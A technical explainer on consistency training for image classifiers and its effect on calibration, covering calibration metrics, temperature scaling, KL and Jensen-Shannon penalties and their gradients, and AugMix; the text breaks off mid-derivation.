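# Consistency training between clean and corrupted inputs and its effect on calibration

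## Calibration, input corruption and consistency training

Consistency training methods train a machine-learning model to give similar predictions for an input and an altered copy of it. For classifiers, this usually means adding a term to the training loss that grows as the two predictions diverge. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated classifier is correct on about 80 of every 100 predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.8.

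Researchers developed consistency training mainly to make models more accurate and more stable under noise. Whether it also makes their confidence more trustworthy is a separate question that matters in practice. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its image network is unsure. This only works if the network's confidence drops when the image gets worse.

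### One image and its corrupted copy

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose that a sharp photograph of a cat gives

- cat 0.80, dog 0.15, fox 0.05,

and that the same photograph with some noise added gives

- cat 0.25, dog 0.70, fox 0.05.

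The confidence of a prediction is its largest probability, here 0.80 for the clean input and 0.70 for the corrupted one. The answer has changed from right to wrong, but the confidence has fallen only slightly. These numbers are invented, but real classifiers can also be unstable. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) shows two neighbouring video frames that look the same to the eye, but a strong classifier of the time gave them "fox" scores of 27% and 63%.

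Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so a single wrong answer at 0.70 confidence does not show that a model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model would get three in ten such answers wrong. A model is overconfident on a group of predictions when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident when its accuracy is higher.

### Measuring calibration

Formally, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

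$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$, so the usual measures sort predictions into bins by confidence. For a bin $B_m$, let $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ be the share of correct predictions and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

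$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A toy set of ten predictions and two bins shows the arithmetic.

| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.45 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.15 (underconfident) |
| above 0.5 | 0.82, 0.88, 0.90, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.90 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 (overconfident) |

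Each bin holds half the predictions, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.225. This value depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, the two errors would partly cancel and ECE would be 0.075, the difference between the overall confidence of 0.675 and the overall accuracy of 0.60.

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight:

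$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

For the toy set it is about 0.237. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) report this version, with bins of 100 predictions each, in *AugMix*, which introduces a method of training image classifiers on mixtures of altered images. Guo and colleagues report ECE with 15 bins of equal width, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

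Two further scores need no bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. For one input with $K$ classes,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others (some papers leave out the division by $K$). The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability of the correct class and adds up over the test set:

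$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The clean cat photograph contributes 0.022 to the first and 0.22 to the second, and the noisy copy contributes 0.352 and 1.39. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets the best expected score when its probabilities match the true ones. ECE lacks this property. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues, in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, point out that a model has an ECE of zero but is useless if it always predicts the most common class with a confidence equal to that class's share of the data.

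The toy set has a milder form of the same problem. Both bins have an accuracy of 0.60, so high confidence doesn't help identify which answers are right. Replacing all ten confidences with 0.60 would bring the ECE to zero without fixing this. Hendrycks and colleagues give a decomposition of the Brier score that shows the problem. When the score is computed only from the confidence and whether the answer was right, it equals the square of the RMS calibration error plus a "refinement" term, the average of $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy at each confidence level. In the toy set, treating each confidence as its bin's average, the sum is 0.056 + 0.24, and recalibration can remove only the 0.056.

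Networks trained to minimise NLL can be miscalibrated even though NLL rewards true probabilities. Guo and colleagues trace the problem to overfitting. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence in them. When they trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while it was overfitting to NLL, so its classifications improved even as its probabilities became less accurate.

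### The corruption benchmarks

Most of the image evidence on calibration under corruption rests on one set of benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of algorithmic damage to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The types fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
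- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption type comes at five severities, from barely visible to extreme, so ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of the data. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 types and five severities to the test sets of CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100, which have 10,000 images each.

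Researchers may train on other distortions, but they should keep the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions out of training, because networks tend to learn the particular corruption they see. Earlier work had found, for example, that fine-tuning on one kind of blur did not carry over to other kinds. Researchers can tune their methods on four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) without touching the test set. They often report ImageNet-C results as a mean corruption error. For each corruption type, they sum a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. They then average the results over the 15 types. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a rise in classification error from 22% on ordinary ImageNet images to 64% on ImageNet-C.

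### Temperature scaling and where it fails

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, and any claim that a training method improves calibration has to be read against it. After training, one divides all the logits $z$ by a single number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \; \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_k.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. With $T = 2$, the noisy cat photograph goes from (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) to about (0.32, 0.54, 0.14). Dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change their order, so the answer is still "dog" and accuracy stays the same.

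Temperature scaling is crude but works remarkably well. On the CIFAR-100 network above, Guo and colleagues report that it reduced ECE from 0.127 to 0.010. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it as a baseline partly because it removes a general tendency to high or low confidence that can hide other differences between models.

Temperature scaling assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. Corrupting the test inputs breaks this assumption. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.94 on clean images. A temperature slightly above 1 closes the gap. On blurred images, accuracy might drop to 0.60 while confidence drops only to 0.88. Closing this gap requires a much higher temperature, which can't be determined from the clean data.

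*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured how input corruption affects calibration. It tested networks on 80 corrupted versions of each image set, made with 16 corruption types (the standard set has 15) at five severities, and reported the quartiles of expected calibration error (ECE) across those versions.

| Data and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
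|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untreated | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, untreated | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Temperature scaling still improved calibration on both image sets, so "fails" is too strong, but the remaining error was 0.18 or more on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. On a third task, predicting clicks on advertisements from data with randomly replaced features, it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. A method that acts during training might reduce these errors, and consistency training is one candidate.

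### Stable, accurate and calibrated predictions

A consistency loss directly rewards stability, which people easily mistake for the two things they usually want from it. Hendrycks and Dietterich define accuracy and stability separately. For a classifier $f$, accuracy under corruption is the probability that $f(c(x)) = y$, where $c$ is a random corruption and $y$ the correct label. Stability is the probability that $f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random perturbation, so it doesn't depend on the correct label. Accuracy and stability can also move in opposite directions. Adding batch normalisation, a standard rescaling layer, to the VGG-19 network made it more accurate on corrupted images but less stable under small perturbations.

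Extreme cases show that stability, accuracy and calibration are separate properties. On ten equally common classes, a program that always outputs "cat" with a confidence of 0.99 is perfectly stable, right one time in ten, and overconfident by 0.89. Lowering its stated confidence to 0.10 makes it calibrated but no more accurate. A random classifier with roughly uniform probabilities is also approximately calibrated, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. Training runs start near this point. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) found that their networks were almost perfectly smooth before training, since their initial outputs were close to uniform around every input.

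A "stable" classifier could be one whose predicted label stays the same or one whose probabilities do, and the near-uniform classifier shows that these are different properties. Its top class can change between two copies of an image because one class now has a probability of 0.101 and another has 0.100, even though the two probability vectors are practically identical. Consistency losses like the one in AugMix act on the probabilities.

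### The general objective and its early history

Write $x$ for a clean input, $x'$ for its altered copy and $p(\cdot \mid x)$ for the vector of predicted probabilities. The general objective is

$$L = \ell\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x),\, y\bigr) + \lambda\, D\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid x')\bigr).$$

The first term is the ordinary task loss, usually NLL. The second is the consistency loss, weighted by $\lambda$. It uses a divergence $D$, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The alteration must preserve the label, or the loss will push the model to make similar predictions for inputs whose correct labels differ.

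The label $y$ appears only in the first term. For the cat photograph, $D$ shrinks if the noisy prediction moves towards the clean one, which helps, but it also shrinks if the clean prediction moves towards "dog". If the model had predicted "dog" at 0.98 for both copies, $D$ would have been zero. Training on $D$ can therefore improve calibration only indirectly, by raising accuracy on corrupted inputs to match the confidence or by lowering confidence to match the accuracy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) makes the same point about language models, stating that "consistency is not the same as correctness". For these models, "consistency training" now covers many procedures that train a model to agree with itself across prompts, samples or answer formats.

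The objective also differs from plain data augmentation, which feeds the altered copy to the task loss with the original label. When Zheng and colleagues trained an image-ranking network this way on noisy copies, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 and then 5,065 as the noise grew. They therefore computed the task loss only on clean images and used the noisy copies only in the consistency term. Many later methods use altered copies in both terms, which makes it hard to tell which term produced a gain.

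The penalty has several precursors. In *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014) perturbed the network itself by switching off random units during training, as dropout does. One version computed the task loss on the unperturbed network alone and penalised disagreement under perturbation. On handwritten digits it gave 1.08% error, against 1.05% for ordinary dropout. Noise on the input is a special case, since a network can begin with a layer that copies its input. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces random noise with the small perturbation that changes the prediction most. In a fuller account, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) use the current prediction for the unaltered input as a fixed target, which is now called a stop-gradient. The stability training of Zheng and colleagues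 used random noise on images. They call their penalty a KL divergence, but the formula they print is a cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy (the spread) of the clean prediction. Without a stop-gradient, minimising it can also make the clean prediction more confident. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared stability training with data augmentation on ImageNet and found it as good or better for specific transformations, and more robust to distortions absent from training. All of this work aimed at lower error or steadier outputs, and calibration was considered only later.

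## Measuring and penalising the difference between two predictions

The general objective does not specify which divergence $D$ to use or which of the two predictions may change to reduce it. Both choices affect confidence. Given the same pair of predictions, one design makes the corrupted prediction more confident, while another makes the clean one less confident.

For example, a two-class model might predict $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ on the clean input and $q = (0.6, 0.4)$ on the corrupted one. It picks the same class both times, but with less confidence on the corrupted input.

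### KL divergence in both directions

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log-ratio of two sets of probabilities, with the first set as the weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero when the two predictions agree on every class and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For the example,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.3649 - 0.1386 \approx 0.226,$$

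$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.1} = -0.2433 + 0.5545 \approx 0.311.$$

The first number is how much the average NLL would rise if a model used the corrupted probabilities instead of the clean ones and the true labels followed the clean prediction, with the first class right nine times in ten. This increase is 0.226 nats. The second number is the increase from using the clean probabilities instead of the corrupted ones if the labels followed the corrupted prediction.

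The two directions give different values because they weight the classes differently. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ becomes large when $q$ gives almost no probability to a class that is likely under $p$, and infinite if $q$ gives it none. The mean of the two directions, the symmetrised KL, is 0.269 here. It treats both predictions alike but still has no upper limit.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each prediction with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$, which is (0.75, 0.25) in the example:

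$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) = \tfrac12(0.0725 + 0.0541) \approx 0.063.$$

Since $m$ gives some probability to every class that $p$ or $q$ does, the result is always finite. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, give the general form for $M$ distributions with weights $\pi_i$ that add up to one:

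$$\mathrm{JSD}_\pi(p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(M)}) = H\Bigl(\sum_i \pi_i p^{(i)}\Bigr) - \sum_i \pi_i H(p^{(i)}).$$

Here $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ is the entropy of a distribution, a measure of its spread. In the example, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.562, and the two predictions have an average entropy of 0.499. The difference is again 0.063.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain the JSD through a guessing game. A fair coin selects the clean or the corrupted prediction, and a class label is drawn from the selected one. The JSD is the average amount by which seeing the label reduces uncertainty about the coin. Before the draw, that uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. With a clean prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and a corrupted prediction of (0.6, 0.4), the probability that the label came from the clean prediction is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 if it is the first class and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it is the second.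 The average remaining uncertainty is 0.630 nats, so the JSD is 0.063 nats. If the two predictions were identical, it would be zero.

The game also shows why the JSD has an upper bound. Seeing a label cannot remove more uncertainty about its source than there was at the start. With $M$ equally weighted distributions, that uncertainty is $\ln M$, so the JSD is at most $\ln M$. Hendrycks and colleagues use three distributions, one from the clean image and two from altered copies, and state the bound as the logarithm of the number of classes. That bound is also valid, but it is looser than $\ln 3$ when there are more than three classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is about 6.91, compared with about 1.10 for $\ln 3$.

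The bound matters most when the two predictions differ greatly. The table compares the corruption in the example with a milder one and with one that makes the model confident in the other class.

| Corrupted prediction | KL(clean‖corrupted) | KL(corrupted‖clean) | Mean of the two | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.269 | 0.063 |
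| (0.001, 0.999) | 5.892 | 2.292 | 4.092 | 0.522 |

Under KL divergence, a single corrupted copy whose prediction is far from the clean one can outweigh dozens of ordinary copies in a batch. That may be appropriate if the model is wrong about the copy. But if the corruption has destroyed the object in the picture, the penalty trains the model to be confident about something it can no longer see. A bounded loss limits the harm by capping how much each copy can add to the total.

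With three predictions, the JSD penalises both the gap between the clean prediction and the average of the predictions on the two altered copies, and the gap between those two predictions. For example, if the clean prediction is (0.9, 0.1) and the predictions on the copies are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2), the JSD is 0.044. The first gap contributes 0.028 and the second 0.016.

### What the gradient does to each prediction

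Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which shifts each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. Suppose first that the clean prediction $p$ is a fixed target and only the corrupted prediction $q = \mathrm{softmax}(z)$ can move. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to each probability is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial q_j} = -\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

and the derivatives of the softmax are $\partial q_j/\partial z_i = q_i(1-q_i)$ for $j = i$ and $-q_i q_j$ otherwise. Multiplying and summing over $j$ gives

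$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_i} = -p_i + q_i\sum_j p_j = q_i - p_i.$$

The gradient is the corrupted prediction minus the clean one. This is a standard result from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger one's predictions. *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) derives it for logits divided by a temperature, and *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (2021) starts the same derivation from a loss that also contains a label term. In the example, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.3), so descent raises the first logit of the corrupted input and lowers the second. Each entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1, although the KL divergence has no upper limit.

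Now fix the corrupted prediction and let the clean one move. The same chain rule gives, for the clean logits,

$$p_i\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right).$$

For the first class, this gradient is 0.9 × (0.405 − 0.226) = 0.161. Because it is positive, descent lowers the first logit and makes the clean prediction less confident. Unlike the other gradient, this one has no upper limit as $q_i$ approaches zero.

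### Which prediction moves

Published methods differ on whether the gradient passes through the clean prediction, sometimes without discussing it. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (UDA), Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) compute the clean prediction with a frozen copy of the current weights, so the gradient passes only through the prediction on the corrupted input. The penalty is a cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as KL divergence here because the two differ only by a constant when the target is fixed.

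Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, put a stop-gradient on the corrupted prediction in the consistency term of their objective, SUA, so the clean prediction has to move towards the corrupted one. They write that this leads the model to match its output on the reference input, but the formula has the reverse effect.

Other methods let gradients flow through both predictions. AugMix does this with the three-way JSD. *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the symmetrised KL between two passes of the same input with different units switched off, so neither pass is the "clean" one. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) uses the KL in one direction only, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, and its printed algorithm has no stop-gradient.

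The next table applies each penalty to the example. A positive entry means gradient descent raises the logit of the first class and therefore the confidence. If the first class is the correct label, the ordinary NLL term pushes the clean logit up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The last column gives the loss weight $\lambda$ at which the penalty cancels this push.

| Penalty | Push on clean logit | Push on corrupted logit | Cancelling weight |
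|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fixed, KL or cross-entropy (UDA) | 0 | +0.300 | none |
| Corrupted fixed, KL (SUA) | −0.161 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Both free, one-way KL (Khazem's loss) | −0.161 | +0.300 | 0.62 |
| Both free, symmetrised KL (R-Drop) | −0.231 | +0.365 | 0.43 |
| Both free, two-way JSD (AugMix uses three) | −0.049 | +0.083 | 2.02 |
| Both free, cross-entropy with the clean side as target | +0.036 | +0.300 | none |

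When the clean prediction is the fixed target, the penalty does not directly affect its confidence. It makes the corrupted prediction as confident as the clean one, which helps calibration if the model is as accurate on corrupted inputs and harms it otherwise. When the corrupted prediction is fixed instead, the penalty lowers clean confidence whenever the corruption makes the model less sure. Designs that fix neither prediction have both effects to some degree. They can slow the late-training growth in confidence that Guo and colleagues described, because the penalty counteracts the NLL term's continued increase of the clean logit, but only while the two predictions still differ.

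The last row is the cross-entropy penalty from the early stability training work, which also rewards a more confident clean prediction. Swapping KL for cross-entropy is therefore harmless in UDA, where the clean prediction is held fixed, but when both predictions are free to change, it reverses the direction in which the penalty pushes the clean one.

When neither prediction is held fixed, the less confident one moves further. The softmax is flatter at high confidence, so the same change in logits moves a probability of 0.9 less than one of 0.6. If the clean probability is 0.9 and the corrupted one is 0.6, a small gradient step on the logits moves the corrupted probability more than four times as far as the clean one, under either the symmetrised KL or the JSD.

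The two-way JSD does little to correct a corrupted copy that is confidently wrong. Take the corrupted prediction (0.001, 0.999) from the earlier table, with the first class correct. With the clean side fixed, KL pushes the corrupted logit up by 0.899, almost as strongly as a label would. The two-way JSD pushes it up by only 0.003 and pushes the clean logit down by 0.108, so it mostly makes the correct prediction less confident. AugMix applies its label term only to the clean image, so nothing else in the loss corrects such a copy directly. However, the penalty acts from the start of training, when predictions are still close to uniform, and it may keep many copies from becoming this confidently wrong.

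All these figures treat the two sets of logits as independent. In a real network the same weights produce both, so a training step that changes the corrupted prediction also changes the clean one. A stop-gradient blocks only the gradient that flows directly through the clean prediction, so UDA can still change confidence on clean inputs. The formula alone doesn't determine whether that confidence rises or falls.

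There is little direct evidence on which design works best. Liang and colleagues argue that sending the gradient through both passes is more efficient than ELD, an older dropout method that sends it through only one. ELD also penalises distances between hidden layers instead of output probabilities, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of the stop-gradient. Africa and Mani tested two methods with an explicit consistency loss on language models, and both hold the clean side fixed. One trains the model to repeat its answer to a plain prompt when the prompt also contains a misleading cue. The other matches internal activations on the two prompts, with a stop-gradient on the plain one.

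### Collapse to a constant output

Every divergence in this section is zero if the model gives the same prediction for every input, and so is its gradient, whichever of the two predictions is held fixed. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, build on this fact. They split a classifier's error into ordinary mistakes and correct answers that small perturbations could overturn, and note that an output that stays constant under noise removes all errors of the second kind, whatever class it favours. Ordinary mistakes remain and need a separate loss.

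The separate task loss prevents the network from collapsing to a constant output. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is uniform, with an average NLL of ln 10, or 2.30, and zero divergence. Suppose an ordinary network reaches a task loss of 0.20 with an average divergence of 0.05. Its total loss is $0.20 + 0.05\lambda$, so the constant output is better only if $\lambda$ exceeds 42. In UDA the task loss covers only the labelled examples, but it also prevents collapse on the unlabelled ones because the network uses the same weights for both.

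Only the NLL term in SUA's loss opposes collapse, although Hiremath and Hiremath write that the stop-gradient "prevents trivial collapse to a uniform distribution". A stop-gradient cannot do this by itself, because it changes the path that training takes but not the outputs at which the consistency loss is zero. Their version may even encourage flat predictions, because it pulls each clean prediction towards a corrupted one that is usually less confident. SUA's second extra term penalises inputs on which the model's sensitivity to perturbation exceeds a multiple of its entropy, but a constant output sets that term to zero too.

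The divergence can also include the label. Englesson and Azizpour take the JSD of the label, written as a distribution with all its probability on one class, and the predictions for several altered copies. They prove that, up to scaling, this splits into a JSD between the label and the average prediction and a JSD among the predictions. A constant output makes the second part zero but not the first. The loss behaves like cross-entropy when the weight on the label distribution is near zero, and like the absolute error, which is bounded and so less sensitive to wrong labels, when the weight is near one. *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* (2021) lists using a JSD for the label term as a difference from AugMix.

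Partial collapse is a more realistic concern. Mixing each prediction in the running example half and half with the uniform distribution changes the clean one to (0.7, 0.3) and the corrupted one to (0.55, 0.45). $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ falls from 0.226 to 0.047, but neither answer changes. A model can thus greatly reduce the penalty by being less confident everywhere, which improves calibration if it was overconfident and harms it if it was not. Hiremath and Hiremath state a lemma that spreading probability evenly lowers sensitivity, and add that accuracy decreases. The claim about accuracy doesn't follow, because they define risk using labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, this risk is one minus the confidence. The lemma therefore shows that confidence falls, while accuracy in the example stays the same.

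Jeong and Shin report such an effect with a penalty that pulls each noisy prediction towards the average over many noisy copies. They drew 10,000 noise samples for one test image from the MNIST handwritten digits and compared the log-probability of the correct class with that of its closest rival. With their training, the gap was smaller than with the alternatives but varied less across the samples. One image can illustrate the mechanism but is weak evidence of how common it is, and the comparison does not measure calibration.

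### The loss weight

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between fitting the labels and agreeing across copies. Very high values favour the flat or constant solutions. The strength of a given weight depends on the divergence it multiplies. For small differences, either direction of KL is about four times the two-way JSD (0.037 and 0.044 against 0.010 in the first row of the divergence table), so a weight of 1 on the symmetrised KL is roughly as strong as a weight of 4 on the JSD.

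Xie and colleagues set the weight to 1 in most of their experiments, and Khazem used 0.5 throughout, a value chosen on CIFAR-100. Liang and colleagues varied the weight for German-to-English translation and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

| Weight on the symmetrised KL | BLEU |
|---|---|
| no penalty | 34.64 |
| 1 | 36.05 |
| 3 | 36.85 |
| 5 | 37.25 |
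| 7 | 37.20 |
| 10 | 36.95 |

The curve is fairly flat around its best value of 5. On language-understanding tasks, however, the weight was chosen from 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the paper attributes such differences to how easily a model overfits each task. BLEU also measures only output quality. The weight that is best for accuracy may not be best for calibration, because $\lambda$ can determine whether clean confidence rises or falls, as the cancelling weights above show.

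### From small divergences to small changes in probability

A divergence in nats is hard to interpret, but Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on how far the probabilities can differ:

$$\sum_k |p_k - q_k| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

In the example the left side is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the right side is 0.67. Neither a single probability nor the confidence can change by more than half the left side, because the differences add up to zero. A KL divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the change in confidence to about 0.07. Because of the square root, reducing this limit tenfold takes a hundredfold reduction in KL. A similar inequality holds for the two-way JSD, with $\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{JSD}}$ on the right.

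The inequality also links agreement in probabilities to agreement in answers. If the gap between the two largest clean probabilities exceeds the total difference, the corrupted input must get the same answer as the clean one. In the example, the gap is 0.8 and the total difference is 0.6, so the answer stays the same. However, a small divergence does not limit the change in accuracy.

Khazem uses Pinsker's inequality to argue that lowering the average consistency loss lowers a network's average sensitivity to perturbation. This holds for the perturbations drawn in training but, as Khazem acknowledges, it does not bound the worst case. Suppose 999 alterations out of 1,000 leave the clean prediction unchanged and one turns it into (0.001, 0.999). The average KL divergence is then only 0.006, yet one alteration reverses the answer with near-certainty, and an attacker would look for that one.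 On CIFAR-100, Khazem's estimate of sensitivity fell from 4.87 to 3.52, but that estimate is also an average, taken over ten noise samples per image, so it does not measure the worst case.

Hiremath and Hiremath make the stronger claim that their score bounds the worst-case risk. Their first inequality uses the largest divergence over all permitted perturbations. They then replace it with the average divergence, which they call an "upper-bounding surrogate", although they correctly call it a lower bound earlier in the paper. Replacing the larger side of an inequality with a smaller quantity can make the inequality false, so their proof does not establish the guarantee.

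Randomised smoothing, the setting of Jeong and Shin's work, changes the classifier so that its average behaviour under noise supports a worst-case guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the network predicts that class with probability $p_1$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$ can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, raising $p_1$ from 0.90 to 0.99 extends this radius from 0.64 to 1.16, so training for agreement under noise directly strengthens the guarantee. The method requires many predictions per input, and Jeong and Shin used 100,000 noise samples for each certificate. The guarantee covers only the returned class and does not extend to the underlying network's confidence.

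## AugMix and calibration on corrupted images

AugMix combines the three-way JSD with a procedure for altering images. Hendrycks and colleagues measured its effect on both error and calibration, using clean and corrupted images, so their results are direct evidence on whether consistency training makes confidence more reliable. The results date from 2019, and newer methods are now more accurate than AugMix.

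### How AugMix alters an image

Varied training images make a network more robust. AugMix creates variety by applying chains of operations to a photograph, such as rotating it, shifting it and then reducing its number of colour levels. Long chains soon produce images that no longer look like photographs, so AugMix keeps its chains short, averages the results of several chains and then blends in the original.

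Making one altered copy takes four steps:

1. Build three chains. For each one, draw three operations at random and keep the first, the first two or all three, with equal probability. The strength of an operation varies too, so a rotation might be 2 degrees one time and −15 degrees the next.
2. Pass the original image through each chain separately.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to one. They come from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, under which every such split is equally likely.
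4. Blend this average with the original, which gets a weight $m$ from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1. This is simply the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

In one formula,

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x).$$

If the chain weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m$ is 0.6, the original makes up 60% of the copy and the chains contribute 20%, 12% and 8%. A pixel with a brightness of 0.50 in the original and 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10 in the three chain outputs has a brightness of 0.536 in the copy. On average, the unaltered photograph makes up half of a copy, which helps keep the label correct.

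Careless alterations can break this condition. Hendrycks and colleagues show a picture of a bird that seems to change species when its colours are swapped. They suspect a similar problem in combining AugMix with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Adding Mixup raised a network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%.

For every training image, AugMix makes two copies independently and runs the network on all three versions. The loss is

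$$L = -\log p_{\text{orig}}(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{orig}}, p_{\text{aug1}}, p_{\text{aug2}}).$$

The copies affect training only through the JSD. A version with a single copy performed worse, and a third copy added little.

### The weight on the consistency loss

The published formula does not specify a value for $\lambda$. The code of Wightman (2020), which is based on the official ImageNet script, uses 12 by default. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which applies the same loss to vision transformers, also gives 12 as the AugMix value.

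This is a heavy weight. In the earlier three-way example, with a clean prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and copies at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2), the JSD of 0.044 becomes a penalty of 0.53, five times the clean image's NLL of 0.105. To see what this does to the clean prediction $p$, write $m$ for the average of the three predictions. The chain rule gives the gradient of the JSD on the clean logits as

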